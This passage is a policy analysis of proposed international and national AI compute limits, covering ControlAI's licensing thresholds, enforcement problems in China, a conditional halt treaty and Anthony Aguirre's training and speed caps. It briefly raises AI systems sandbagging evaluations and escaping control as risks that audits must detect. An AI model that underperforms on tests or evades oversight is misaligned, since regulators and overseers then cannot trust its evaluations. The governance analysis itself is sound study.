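seconds to reach a training limit of C. With ControlAI's figures, the fastest site that needs no compute licence would take 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. At the more realistic half speed it would take more than six.

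| Site | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|
| at the licensing line, about 100 H100s | 10^17 | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^17 | 117 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^18 | 12 days |
| Colossus 2, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 × 10^21 | under 2 hours |

So anyone who wants to cross the training threshold within a few years has to either use a site whose operator tracks its chips and knows its customers, or combine several small sites. ControlAI's plan requires "cloud service providers and data centres" to have a licence, but it doesn't specify whether a company with many small sites must count them together. The answer would matter a good deal, and legislation could easily settle it.

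A hundred H100s fit in thirteen standard servers, and many universities and mid-sized firms have more. Trager and colleagues had suggested licensing data centres from about 1,000 chips, and President Biden's 2023 order required reports only on clusters a thousand times faster than ControlAI's threshold. Small operators would have a lighter burden than developers because they would only have to keep records, but the regulator would have far more sites to supervise.

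ControlAI's brief lets a licensed operator build a site of any computing speed. Colossus 2 could pass the training threshold within a few hours, as the last row of the table shows. To give a year's warning before any single site could reach 10^25 FLOP, a cap would have to limit each site to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or some 320 H100s. That would rule out every large AI data centre now operating, including those that only run finished models. ControlAI relies on operators to notice and report unlicensed runs, which works if the operator is independent of the developer, but many of the largest developers own the data centres they train in.

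An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and decide when to change them. It could also order the shutdown of a model or an application. As algorithms improved, the board would have to lower the speed line along with the training limit. If the training limit fell by a factor of 2.5 each year and the speed line did not change, the time an unlicensed site needed to reach the limit would drop from 3.2 years to 1.3 years after one year and to six months after two. Lowering both at the same rate would keep the time at 3.2 years, but after two years the compute licence would start at 16 H100s.

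ControlAI's briefs include no transition provisions for models trained before the rules took effect. The training licence is for developers who plan to train a model, so it would not apply to one that already exists. The regulator could still delete an existing system that broke one of the four prohibitions, and the board could order the shutdown of any model. Like Miotti and Wasil's ban, an order would do little about a model that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1-405B. Developers who build on that model would be in an odd position, because the application licence covers work on a licensed model and Llama 3.1-405B would never have had a licence.

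### Holding the agreement together

Phase 1 has to keep states in the agreement even though each has reasons to leave. A Narrow Path includes a multinational laboratory, GUARD, which would work on alignment for all members and so give them something to lose by leaving. The general argument for such a laboratory, also made for MAGIC, is that research is safer without competitors.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which Kasten signed, put a different version of the idea to the White House in March 2025. It calls for an international deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their companies and governments, and pay a fair share of the cost. *A Narrow Path* had called for states to coordinate a response without anyone imposing it. The 2025 version might be easier for an American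 president to support, but it would be harder for Beijing to sign. Some of the difference is probably salesmanship, since ControlAI was answering a government that had announced a policy of "global AI dominance".

In the same document, ControlAI forecast that artificial general intelligence was two to four years away, arriving between early 2027 and early 2029. If that is right, a government would have to finish Phase 0 within a single presidential term, and negotiators would have little time for Phase 1. Treaties this ambitious usually take longer. The NPT took almost two years to go from signature to entry into force, after several years of talks.

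### How the plan might fail inside China

In June 2025 ControlAI co-hosted a sprint in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), which came out of the sprint, makes recommendations but concedes that even these would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer highlighted two of the paper's concerns, that systems might sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests) and that states lack incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0.

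Another participant asked whether the plan would work in a one-party state and published the results at greater length. In a desk study, the participant tested four of the plan's assumptions about enforcement against episodes from other Chinese industries. Bilge and Kasten commented on the draft. Because the treaty does not exist, the findings are arguments from analogy, and some of the analogies are better than others.

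The plan calls for national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". The participant doubts this is possible in China, where regulators face pressure from central government, local government and business. Attempts to regulate electricity independently in the early 2000s ran into this pressure, and the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020 showed how exposed regulation is to politics. China's two main AI regulators tend to enforce in campaigns that follow state or Party priorities. On this account, a regulator would let a little under-reporting pass, then a weak test, without openly defying the treaty, until a company was close to superintelligence and the regulator either did not know or was helping.

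The suggested fix is to require competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. It follows the example of China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two national bodies within Party-led ministries. This is a sensible change, but the precedent is limited. The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors, so China chooses which sites to offer them, whereas a compute treaty would have to cover sites a government would prefer to keep private.

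Local officials are the next weak point. Beijing rewards them for growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. Between 2013 and 2017, during a national campaign against air pollution, governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. This changed when Beijing bypassed the local authorities and sent its own inspection teams. The participant expects AI companies and data centres to get similar protection, and notes that Anhui and Guizhou already favour some AI and cloud businesses.

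A treaty cannot easily state that it distrusts a member's provincial officials, so the participant suggests sending equipment, training and standard procedures as technical help, which would also let the international body see what local authorities were doing. Frontier training may be easier to supervise than air pollution was in Hebei, which had many chimneys, because the largest training runs still need a few very large sites. This advantage shrinks as the compute limit falls.

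Companies might also evade a treaty that regulators sincerely support. The plan relies on internal oversight committees and review boards like those at Western drug and nuclear companies. The participant argues that these bodies are often weak in China, and cites Pinduoduo, a large online retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rivals. A committee that cannot restrain its own management will not catch a developer who finds a technical or legal way round a compute threshold. The remedies are technical records of the kind Shavit proposed and an unusual willingness by the state to scrutinise its own firms. The participant thinks the Communist Party committees inside many technology companies could enforce the rules if the Party leadership wanted it, but this would remove what remained of the independent oversight the plan intended.

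The last finding concerns the central government itself. The participant sets out the incentives in a qualitative payoff grid, and the logic fits in one line. A state has reason to stay in the treaty while

G < p × L

where G is what it would gain by breaking out, p is the chance that others respond, and L is what their response would cost it. China depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips, so L is large today. As it learns to make them at scale, L falls, and the treaty weakens although nobody has changed a word of it. The United States, which depends less on others, may already be in that position. If one of them began to support a project that skirted the rules, the other would probably follow.

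This is the strongest of the four findings because it does not depend on analogies with smog or shopping apps and it applies to both of the countries that matter most. It also bears on the order of the phases. The plan deals with defection by states in Phase 1, and the participant argues that it must do so from the beginning. The reviewer had noticed something similar in the other team's work.

The proposed remedies are penalties for leaving, such as sanctions and trade restrictions, and rewards for staying. Members could get access to markets and advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best tested models, and a share of the profits if someone built safe AGI. Advanced chips are an awkward reward because a state that has stockpiled them gains more by breaking out. Participants would sell them only with built-in controls on their use, but Al Ramiah and colleagues found that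 the controls available soonest are the easiest to defeat. Access to tested models is a better reward because, if the models stay on the supplier's computers, the supplier can withdraw access the day a member leaves.

The participant did not conclude that a treaty with China is impossible, and suspected that the United States and its leading companies were currently the bigger obstacle. China's central control may help in one respect, since a government that has decided to stop a company can do so quickly. Regulators face political pressure in the United States too. President Trump ended the American reporting rule on large training runs by executive order. ControlAI's proposal for an American regulator tries to limit such pressure by giving commissioners staggered terms and allowing neither party more than half the seats plus one.

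### From a treaty plan to national bills

ControlAI has since put most of its effort into national legislation. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks countries to adopt the measures at home and then build enough pressure for a treaty. Any citizen can take part by making the case to lawmakers, officials and journalists. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says that if this succeeds, countries across the world will ban the development of superintelligence and an international agreement will enforce the bans. It also criticises groups that only test models for dangerous behaviour, because nothing in their plans stops a company from ignoring the results.

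ControlAI has adapted its regulator brief for the United States and Britain. In the United States, ControlAI wants Congress to turn the government's AI safety institute into an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce, perhaps funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as the drug regulator partly is. In Britain, ControlAI would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers under the science ministry. The general brief, both national versions and the submission to the White House all use the same thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^17 FLOP/s for computing speed.

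ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and begin leading international negotiations. ControlAI wrote the bill with the help of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and its summary gives no compute figure. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, has introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It is a private member's bill, a type that gets little parliamentary time and very rarely becomes law.

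Even if enacted, it would stop few large training runs, because companies carry out most of them in the United States and China. Its value to the campaign is the duty to negotiate and the example it would set for other parliaments. The definition of a precursor would largely have to determine what the law covers, as a FLOP threshold does in the earlier briefs. Lawmakers who define precursors by capability will again face the problem of measuring it, while a definition based on compute will need a threshold and a way to lower it.

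ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, not the building of data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a post for the group, Leahy and Alfour argue that a ban on new data centres in the United States would not directly address the risks and would still leave room to build dangerous AI. They also reject deregulation.

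## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: audits above a threshold, a halt only if risk is too high

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, wants states to promise now that they will stop later if the danger appears, whereas ControlAI wants governments to forbid the most dangerous kinds of AI immediately. The Observatory's director, Otto Barten, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. A March 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, turned the idea into a list of provisions.

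### The case for a conditional halt

Barten shares the campaigners' worry. He thinks alignment research is a poor basis for safety because it has progressed more slowly than AI, people disagree about whose values a superintelligence should follow, and one well-behaved system would not necessarily stop others from being dangerous. He disagrees with PauseAI about timing. A global pause, he wrote, is "not seen as politically palatable by many", because AGI may be a long way off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. But he thinks a breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training. Governments would then have no time to negotiate, so he wants the rules in place beforehand.

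The treaty's mechanism comes from a 2024 article in the journal Science, in which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended "if-then commitments". These are promises that take effect if tests find a dangerous capability specified in advance.

A government gives up little by making such a promise. Until the condition is met, its companies only have to undergo audits, and Barten expected the treaty not to affect any of the AI of 2024. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, would have stopped developers from repeating training runs they had already completed. A condition based on risk would also let developers train very large models that were harmless. Better algorithms would not weaken it as they weaken a fixed FLOP cap, although regulators would still have to lower the threshold at which audits begin.

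A halt would come only when the condition was met, just as a developer was building its most valuable system, and the country with the leading company would lose the most. One reader raised a version of this problem in a comment on Barten's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), a post announcing the paper. The reader noted that large economies have resisted meaningful limits on carbon emissions and that the United States had recently become less willing to bind itself on AI. A cap requires the sacrifice earlier, when each company has less at stake. Other parties can also check a cap by counting chips, but to check a condition they need to know what the model can do.

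Scholefield and colleagues concede that a treaty may require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk, and that people may react only to concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents. In October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to keep a registry of serious security incidents and set standards for containing advanced models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Such a body would provide some of the evidence a conditional treaty needs, but it would not commit anyone to a halt.

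### What the audits would cover

Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the United States and China would both have to join. Developers of models above the threshold would face three kinds of audit.

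- **Model.** Public evaluators would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They would see some or all of its inner workings, including its parameters, whereas an ordinary user sees only its answers.
- **Information security.** Auditors would check how well the developer protects the parameters, code and data. A thief who obtained them could remove a model's safeguards.
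- **Governance.** Auditors would assess how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does this at nuclear sites by reading procedures and interviewing employees.

Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce these audits and cloud reporting fairly soon, because other high-risk industries already have similar rules. However, the power to halt a project depends mainly on the model audits, which are the least developed part.

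The interval between tests would matter because training could outpace testing. If audits began at 10^25 FLOP and the institutes tested a model each time its training compute doubled, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need seven tests. At a site the size of Colossus 2, running at half speed, the first two would fall less than four hours apart and the last two about five days apart. If each test took two weeks, the developer would either leave its chips idle for most of the project or keep training while it waited. The site could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP during a single test, nearly the whole run. The institutes would have to limit the speed of training or accept that a warning might arrive after the run had finished.

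### Can evaluations justify a halt?

Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. For instance, small changes to a prompt's wording can change a model's score. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that low scores on dangerous-capability tests are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may not be able to either.

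A recent American test has the same limitation. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the best models got about 67 per cent right. A regulator cannot judge from that score whether a model is too dangerous. Righetti would first decide what evidence would convince a sceptical policymaker, then design a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a weapon. Such a trial is much harder to design for loss of control, because the institutes would have to find out whether a system would escape without giving it a real chance to do so.

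Barten's article suggests how safe a model should be. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which he gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser American goal of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is five times as high. Either limit would ask a great deal of the tests. Suppose one audited model in fifty would escape control within a year, and the tests catch 90 per cent of these and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. Among the models that pass, the chance of danger is

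(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23%

which is more than a hundred times Barten's limit. To meet it, the tests would have to catch about 99.9 per cent of the dangerous models. About five in six of the models they flagged would be safe, so most halts would stop a harmless project, and companies would soon point this out. The starting figure of one in fifty is invented. If dangerous models were much rarer, models that passed would be safer, but an even larger share of the halts would be mistakes.

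The treaty's wording doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next sentence, states must ensure a pause if the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. For many large models, an institute using today's tests could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. If uncertain cases require a pause, the treaty becomes close to the pause that Barten thought politically unacceptable. Otherwise, a company can continue until someone proves that its model is dangerous.

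Institutes could ask the developer for a safety case, as ControlAI proposes. At first, the developer might argue that its model lacks a certain ability. Later, if the science improves, it might offer mathematical proofs. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped publish a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. This kind of argument stops working once a model has the ability, which is when a halt would matter.

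### Who would give the order

Barten thought the institutes were the best judges because they have technical expertise and, as public bodies, are independent of most AI companies. However, Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, under governments that want their own companies to succeed.

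The treaty has no rule for what happens when institutes disagree. Suppose three institutes estimate the yearly risk from one model at 0.0005, 0.001 and 5 per cent. Under a majority vote, the model is allowed, because two of the estimates are below Barten's limit of 0.002 per cent. If the institutes average their estimates, the result is about 1.7 per cent, and the developer must stop. If only the institute in the developer's home country counts, the outcome depends on where the developer is based.

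China is the largest gap in the existing network. In TIME, Barten listed a Chinese institute among those that could decide, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that China has no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together do similar work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, founded the network in November 2024. China was not one of them and was still absent when the members met in Seoul in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

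The network has also narrowed its aims. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that help governments understand risks and suggest solutions. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change that MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) linked to a new emphasis on testing methods. Its first joint guidance, completed in 2026, covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Common methods would help institutes resolve disagreements, but would not give any of them authority to stop a training run.

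The American member is poorly placed to act as an independent judge. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as it is now called, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

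Britain's institute has more money but no legal power to see a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. An American official said that these were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Britain regained access after 17 days, long enough for a developer with a very large data centre to finish a frontier training run.

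A treaty could give the institutes a legal right of access, protected budgets and leaders a government could not easily dismiss. Scholefield and colleagues do not include these protections, and Washington is unlikely to offer them at present. When the British prime minister proposed a single set of global principles that month, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

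### The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes new bodies to make these decisions. States would first agree on broad objectives, such as sharing the benefits of AI and reducing its global risks, and then negotiate protocols on specific subjects. The first priority would be a protocol on AI safety with four levels of risk.

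| Assessed risk to the world | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | anyone may develop the system, subject to national law |
| Manageable | developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | only a joint international laboratory may develop and run it |
| Unacceptable | nobody may develop it until better safety measures exist |

A political council would decide how much risk the world should accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk a given system poses. Scholefield and colleagues leave both questions to the institutes, but separating them is sensible because knowing how to test a model does not qualify anyone to decide what chance of catastrophe the world should accept. An agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes between states.

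Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose that when scientists disagree, the commission should produce a reasonable range of estimates and regulators should use the most cautious one. In the example of the three institutes, they would use the 5 per cent estimate. This rule also gives companies a reason to pay for better evaluation, since better evidence could narrow the range. But the dispute would then be over which estimates are reasonable. Most advanced models may count as unacceptable if the commission must include the most worried experts, while the rule would add little caution if it may leave them out.

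Unlike MAGIC, the joint laboratory would take over only the systems in the third tier. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few or no systems would be restricted to it. If AI advanced quickly and safety research went poorly, even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models. Scholefield and colleagues exempt no laboratory.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect compute and model size to serve as proxies until scientists can measure risk more directly, so their tiers would probably begin as FLOP thresholds. They admit that getting enough assurance about an unprecedented technology may not be technically feasible.

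Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most of the institutions to the protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly. A further risk is that a state could then join the convention, take part in its conferences and never accept the protocol that contains the limits. The United States joined the UN climate convention in this way but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, would reduce this risk by writing specific obligations into the convention itself wherever states already agree. At present, those might include security audits and incident reporting. A duty to halt training would probably have to wait for a later protocol, which the United States and China would both have to ratify for the halt to work.

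## Anthony Aguirre's caps on training and on running speed

Anthony Aguirre wants governments to limit how much compute may be used to train an AI system and how fast the system may run. He is a physics professor and, according to the Future of Life Institute, its co-founder and executive director. He first argued for both limits in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) and published a longer version, *Keep the Future Human*, in March 2025.

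The gates are two thresholds, full AGI and superintelligence, that Aguirre wants nobody to cross until it is safe. Full AGI, as he defines it, could do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence would go beyond that. He expects the compute limits to prevent superintelligence, and relies mainly on liability law and licensing to prevent full AGI.

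### The two ceilings

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, Aguirre asks every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to set two hard limits. The total compute used to produce any AI output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could compute its outputs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

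Aguirre noted that his training cap, 10^27 FLOP, was more than anyone had used to train a system. A month earlier, xAI's Grok-3 had become the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known training run as of September 2026, used half the compute the cap allows. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have passed the cap around the end of 2025. xAI's Colossus 2 cluster, running at half speed, could reach the cap in 16 days.

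*A Narrow Path* also proposes a limit on speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement measures, lists its bans as above 10^27 FLOP and above 10^19 FLOP/s. ControlAI's later briefs for legislators leave out both bans.

### Why running speed matters

Once a developer has trained a model, more chips let it run more copies, or run each copy faster, while the training compute stays the same. If one copy needs r FLOP/s to work at human speed, hardware with a speed of S can run

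N = S / r

copies. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token and that keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second, so r is about 4 × 10^15. A thousand H100s at peak speed could therefore run about 250 copies, and Colossus 2 about 380,000. A cap on training compute would treat both cases alike.

Unlike human workers, copies also work without tiring and communicate at machine speed, and a developer can transfer what one has learned to the others. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster. In one eight-hour day, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or 20 working weeks. The executive could not follow what they were doing, let alone correct it.

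Using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 works through many steps before answering, and Aguirre thinks it probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. People solve these puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP/s to match their speed. The table applies his speed limit to his estimates.

| Model and task | FLOP/s needed for human speed | Copies the limit would allow at human speed |
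|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, producing text | 4 × 10^15 | about 25,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, producing text | as little as 3 × 10^14 | about 330,000 |
| o3, solving ARC-AGI puzzles | about 10^20 | 1 |

The cap on running speed is strict for o3 on hard puzzles but loose for ordinary text. It would allow 250 copies of GPT-4 to work together at a hundred times human speed, as in the example of the overwhelmed executive, though with less able staff. The cap also allows more as inference requires less computation. Llama 3.1-405B performs comparably to GPT-4 but takes about a thirteenth as many FLOP to run.

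### What counts towards the limits

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* contain rules for counting compute. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, whether it occurs in pre-training, post-training or inference.

- A fine-tuned model carries the compute of the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the data.
- A distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, also carries the larger model's compute.
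- Trial models that a person examines and discards do not count.
- If an AI's output becomes the input of another AI, the first system's compute counts too, unless a person has significantly changed the input.

These rules close several gaps left by a narrow definition of a training run. A company could not train a model up to the cap, use it to train a second one, and report only the second run. But it could train many candidates and have an employee pick the best, and only that one's compute would count toward the cap.

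The training cap also limits how long a system can work unsupervised, because running compute counts toward the same total. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would use up 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. If its training had taken as much compute as Grok 4's, it would have 58 days. The count for running compute would restart whenever a person significantly changed the input, so supervised work could continue indefinitely. Aguirre doesn't define a significant change. Elsewhere in the essay, he worries that people will end up clicking "yes, go ahead" on whatever an AI recommends. A regulator would have to decide that such a click does not restart the count.

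Copies that answer separate users do not affect one another's outputs, so under this definition each would have its own speed limit, and a provider could run millions of them. But Aguirre also suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, which would count all the copies together. A treaty would have to choose between the definition, which limits teams of cooperating systems, and the approximation, which limits the size of an AI service.

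If applied strictly, the rules would also make almost any new model illegal, because developers train on web text, some of which comes from AI. If the training data contained unedited output from two separate models of Grok 4's size, 10^27 FLOP would count toward the new model's total before its own training began. The rules need a minimum below which such influence doesn't count. There is time to set one, since Aguirre would start with good-faith estimates every quarter and only later require cryptographic proof of the compute behind each output.

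### Controls in the chips

Aguirre compares his scheme to the security hardware in mobile phones, which lets an owner disable a stolen phone remotely. An AI chip with similar hardware could sign messages with its own secret key. An authority, which he calls a "governor", could then check or restrict the chip's use. By default the governor would be the company that sells the chip, but a chip could also require signatures from several governors, such as one in the United States and one in China.

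A governor could locate a chip by timing its replies. If a signed answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The governor could also restrict which chips connect to one another or require renewable licences, two of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues assessed. Limiting connections would cap the speed of a cluster. It would do less to stop copies of a model in different clusters from working together, because they can exchange text, which needs very little bandwidth.

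Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version of the controls, but controls added through firmware are the easiest to defeat. He expects more robust ones to need new generations of chips.

Aguirre relies on the supply chain to keep the scheme small. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. They agree that governments could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may remain unaccounted for.

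In their tables, Aguirre's plan includes licensing, kill switches and a registry of chip locations, but no on-site inspectors and no way of finding hidden sites. This omission matters less for a high cap than for a low one. Satellites can usually detect a data centre with 10,000 H100s unless its owner conceals it. Running at half speed, that many chips would take 6.4 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, but a little over two days to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI draft. At that speed, a concealed site of 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, would reach Aguirre's cap in under eight months.

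### From an American pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example, the American government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. The government would encourage other countries to do the same and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse. Within about a year, it would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a governor to keep computing.

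The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency similar to the IAEA. Chips would send usage data to this agency as well as to the governor. Members would restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries outside the agreement and help one another manage their systems. The outline has no rules for voting, entry into force or withdrawal.

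Aguirre thinks each government must first decide, for its own reasons, that it doesn't want superintelligence, as Washington and Moscow came to see that neither could win a nuclear war. The treaty would then assure each that the other was keeping to the same decision, though he doesn't expect it to persuade either one to give up superintelligence. He endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take more political will than his own proposal.

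The American pause would have disrupted little in March 2025, because no known training run had reached the limit. Governments would also have avoided the problem that Miotti and Wasil's ban created for models already on sale. The pause would become more disruptive, and so harder to start, as companies approached the 10^27 limit and the danger seemed closer.

### Liability and licences below the cap

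Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is general if it can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. He thinks the worst risks come from systems strong in all three, a combination that only humans have now. His proposed licensing scheme is stricter for systems that combine more of these properties.

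| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | weak in all three | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | strong in two | registration | safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | guaranteed bounds on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
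| 4 | above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | prohibited | prohibited |

Most useful AI would stay legal, including systems that are autonomous but narrow, such as self-driving cars, and systems that are intelligent but narrow, such as the protein model AlphaFold, which was trained with about 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute. General assistants that don't act on their own would also be allowed. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and argues that they could deliver nearly everything people want from AI, though some cures would take longer.

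The tiers are hard to keep separate. Aguirre rates o3 as strong in intelligence, and o3 is also general, which puts it in tier 2. Software that lets it plan and act for hours could move it to tier 3 without further training. He concedes that greatly improving one property tends to strengthen the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

New regulators take years to set up, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers and operators of systems strong in all three properties would pay for any harm those systems caused, and victims would not have to prove fault, as is already the case for carriers of explosives. All the companies responsible would be jointly liable and divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and courts could order a dangerous project to stop. Ordinary liability would still apply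 to systems that were weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.

The exemption from strict liability would also apply to any system below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. This is a weakness because, if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in September 2027 would achieve as much as a run of 10^27 FLOP did in March 2025. Unless regulators had lowered the threshold by then, a developer could build a model as capable as the cap had originally allowed and escape strict liability, even if the model was strong in all three properties.

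### Whether the cap is low enough

The cap alone would not prevent most of the dangers Aguirre describes, which include mass unemployment, pervasive surveillance, concentrated power, war between countries racing for AGI, and loss of control over AI systems. He writes that existing AI is already causing many of these harms. He also concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low".

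Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is not low by his own earlier reasoning. In 2023 he suggested that 10^25 FLOP might mark the line between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them, and he compared a tenfold difference in training compute to the difference between a three-year-old and a 30-year-old. His cap is two tenfold steps above that line. The comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that AGI would need more than 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues responded to uncertainty in the opposite way. They set their ban slightly below the compute of leading models in mid-2025, because experience with those models showed what appeared safe.

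Aguirre also warns in a note that developing a system before deciding whether it is safe is dangerous, because companies will press to use what they have paid for. A cap above every known model allows this unless tier 3 stops it. His plan therefore depends on national authorities refusing to approve the training of systems they consider too dangerous. As with other capability rules, it is hard to predict how dangerous a system will be before it is trained.

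The argument that the cap will at least stop superintelligence also relies on the tiers. Aguirre expects AGI to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent. If a company built AGI below the cap, the caps would limit the size of its successors and how fast it worked, but they would not stop it from finding better algorithms. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically even for human researchers.

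Liability deters accidents and misuse, but a company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI has usually done nothing for which a court would award damages. Aguirre notes that built-in safeguards similarly fail to prevent job losses, because the losses come from permitted uses.

### Revising the numbers

Aguirre presents both figures as starting points, "adjustable as appropriate". He writes that a higher or lower training cap might be justified once researchers better understand how capability grows with compute. The international agency he proposes could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like mathematical proof of safety.

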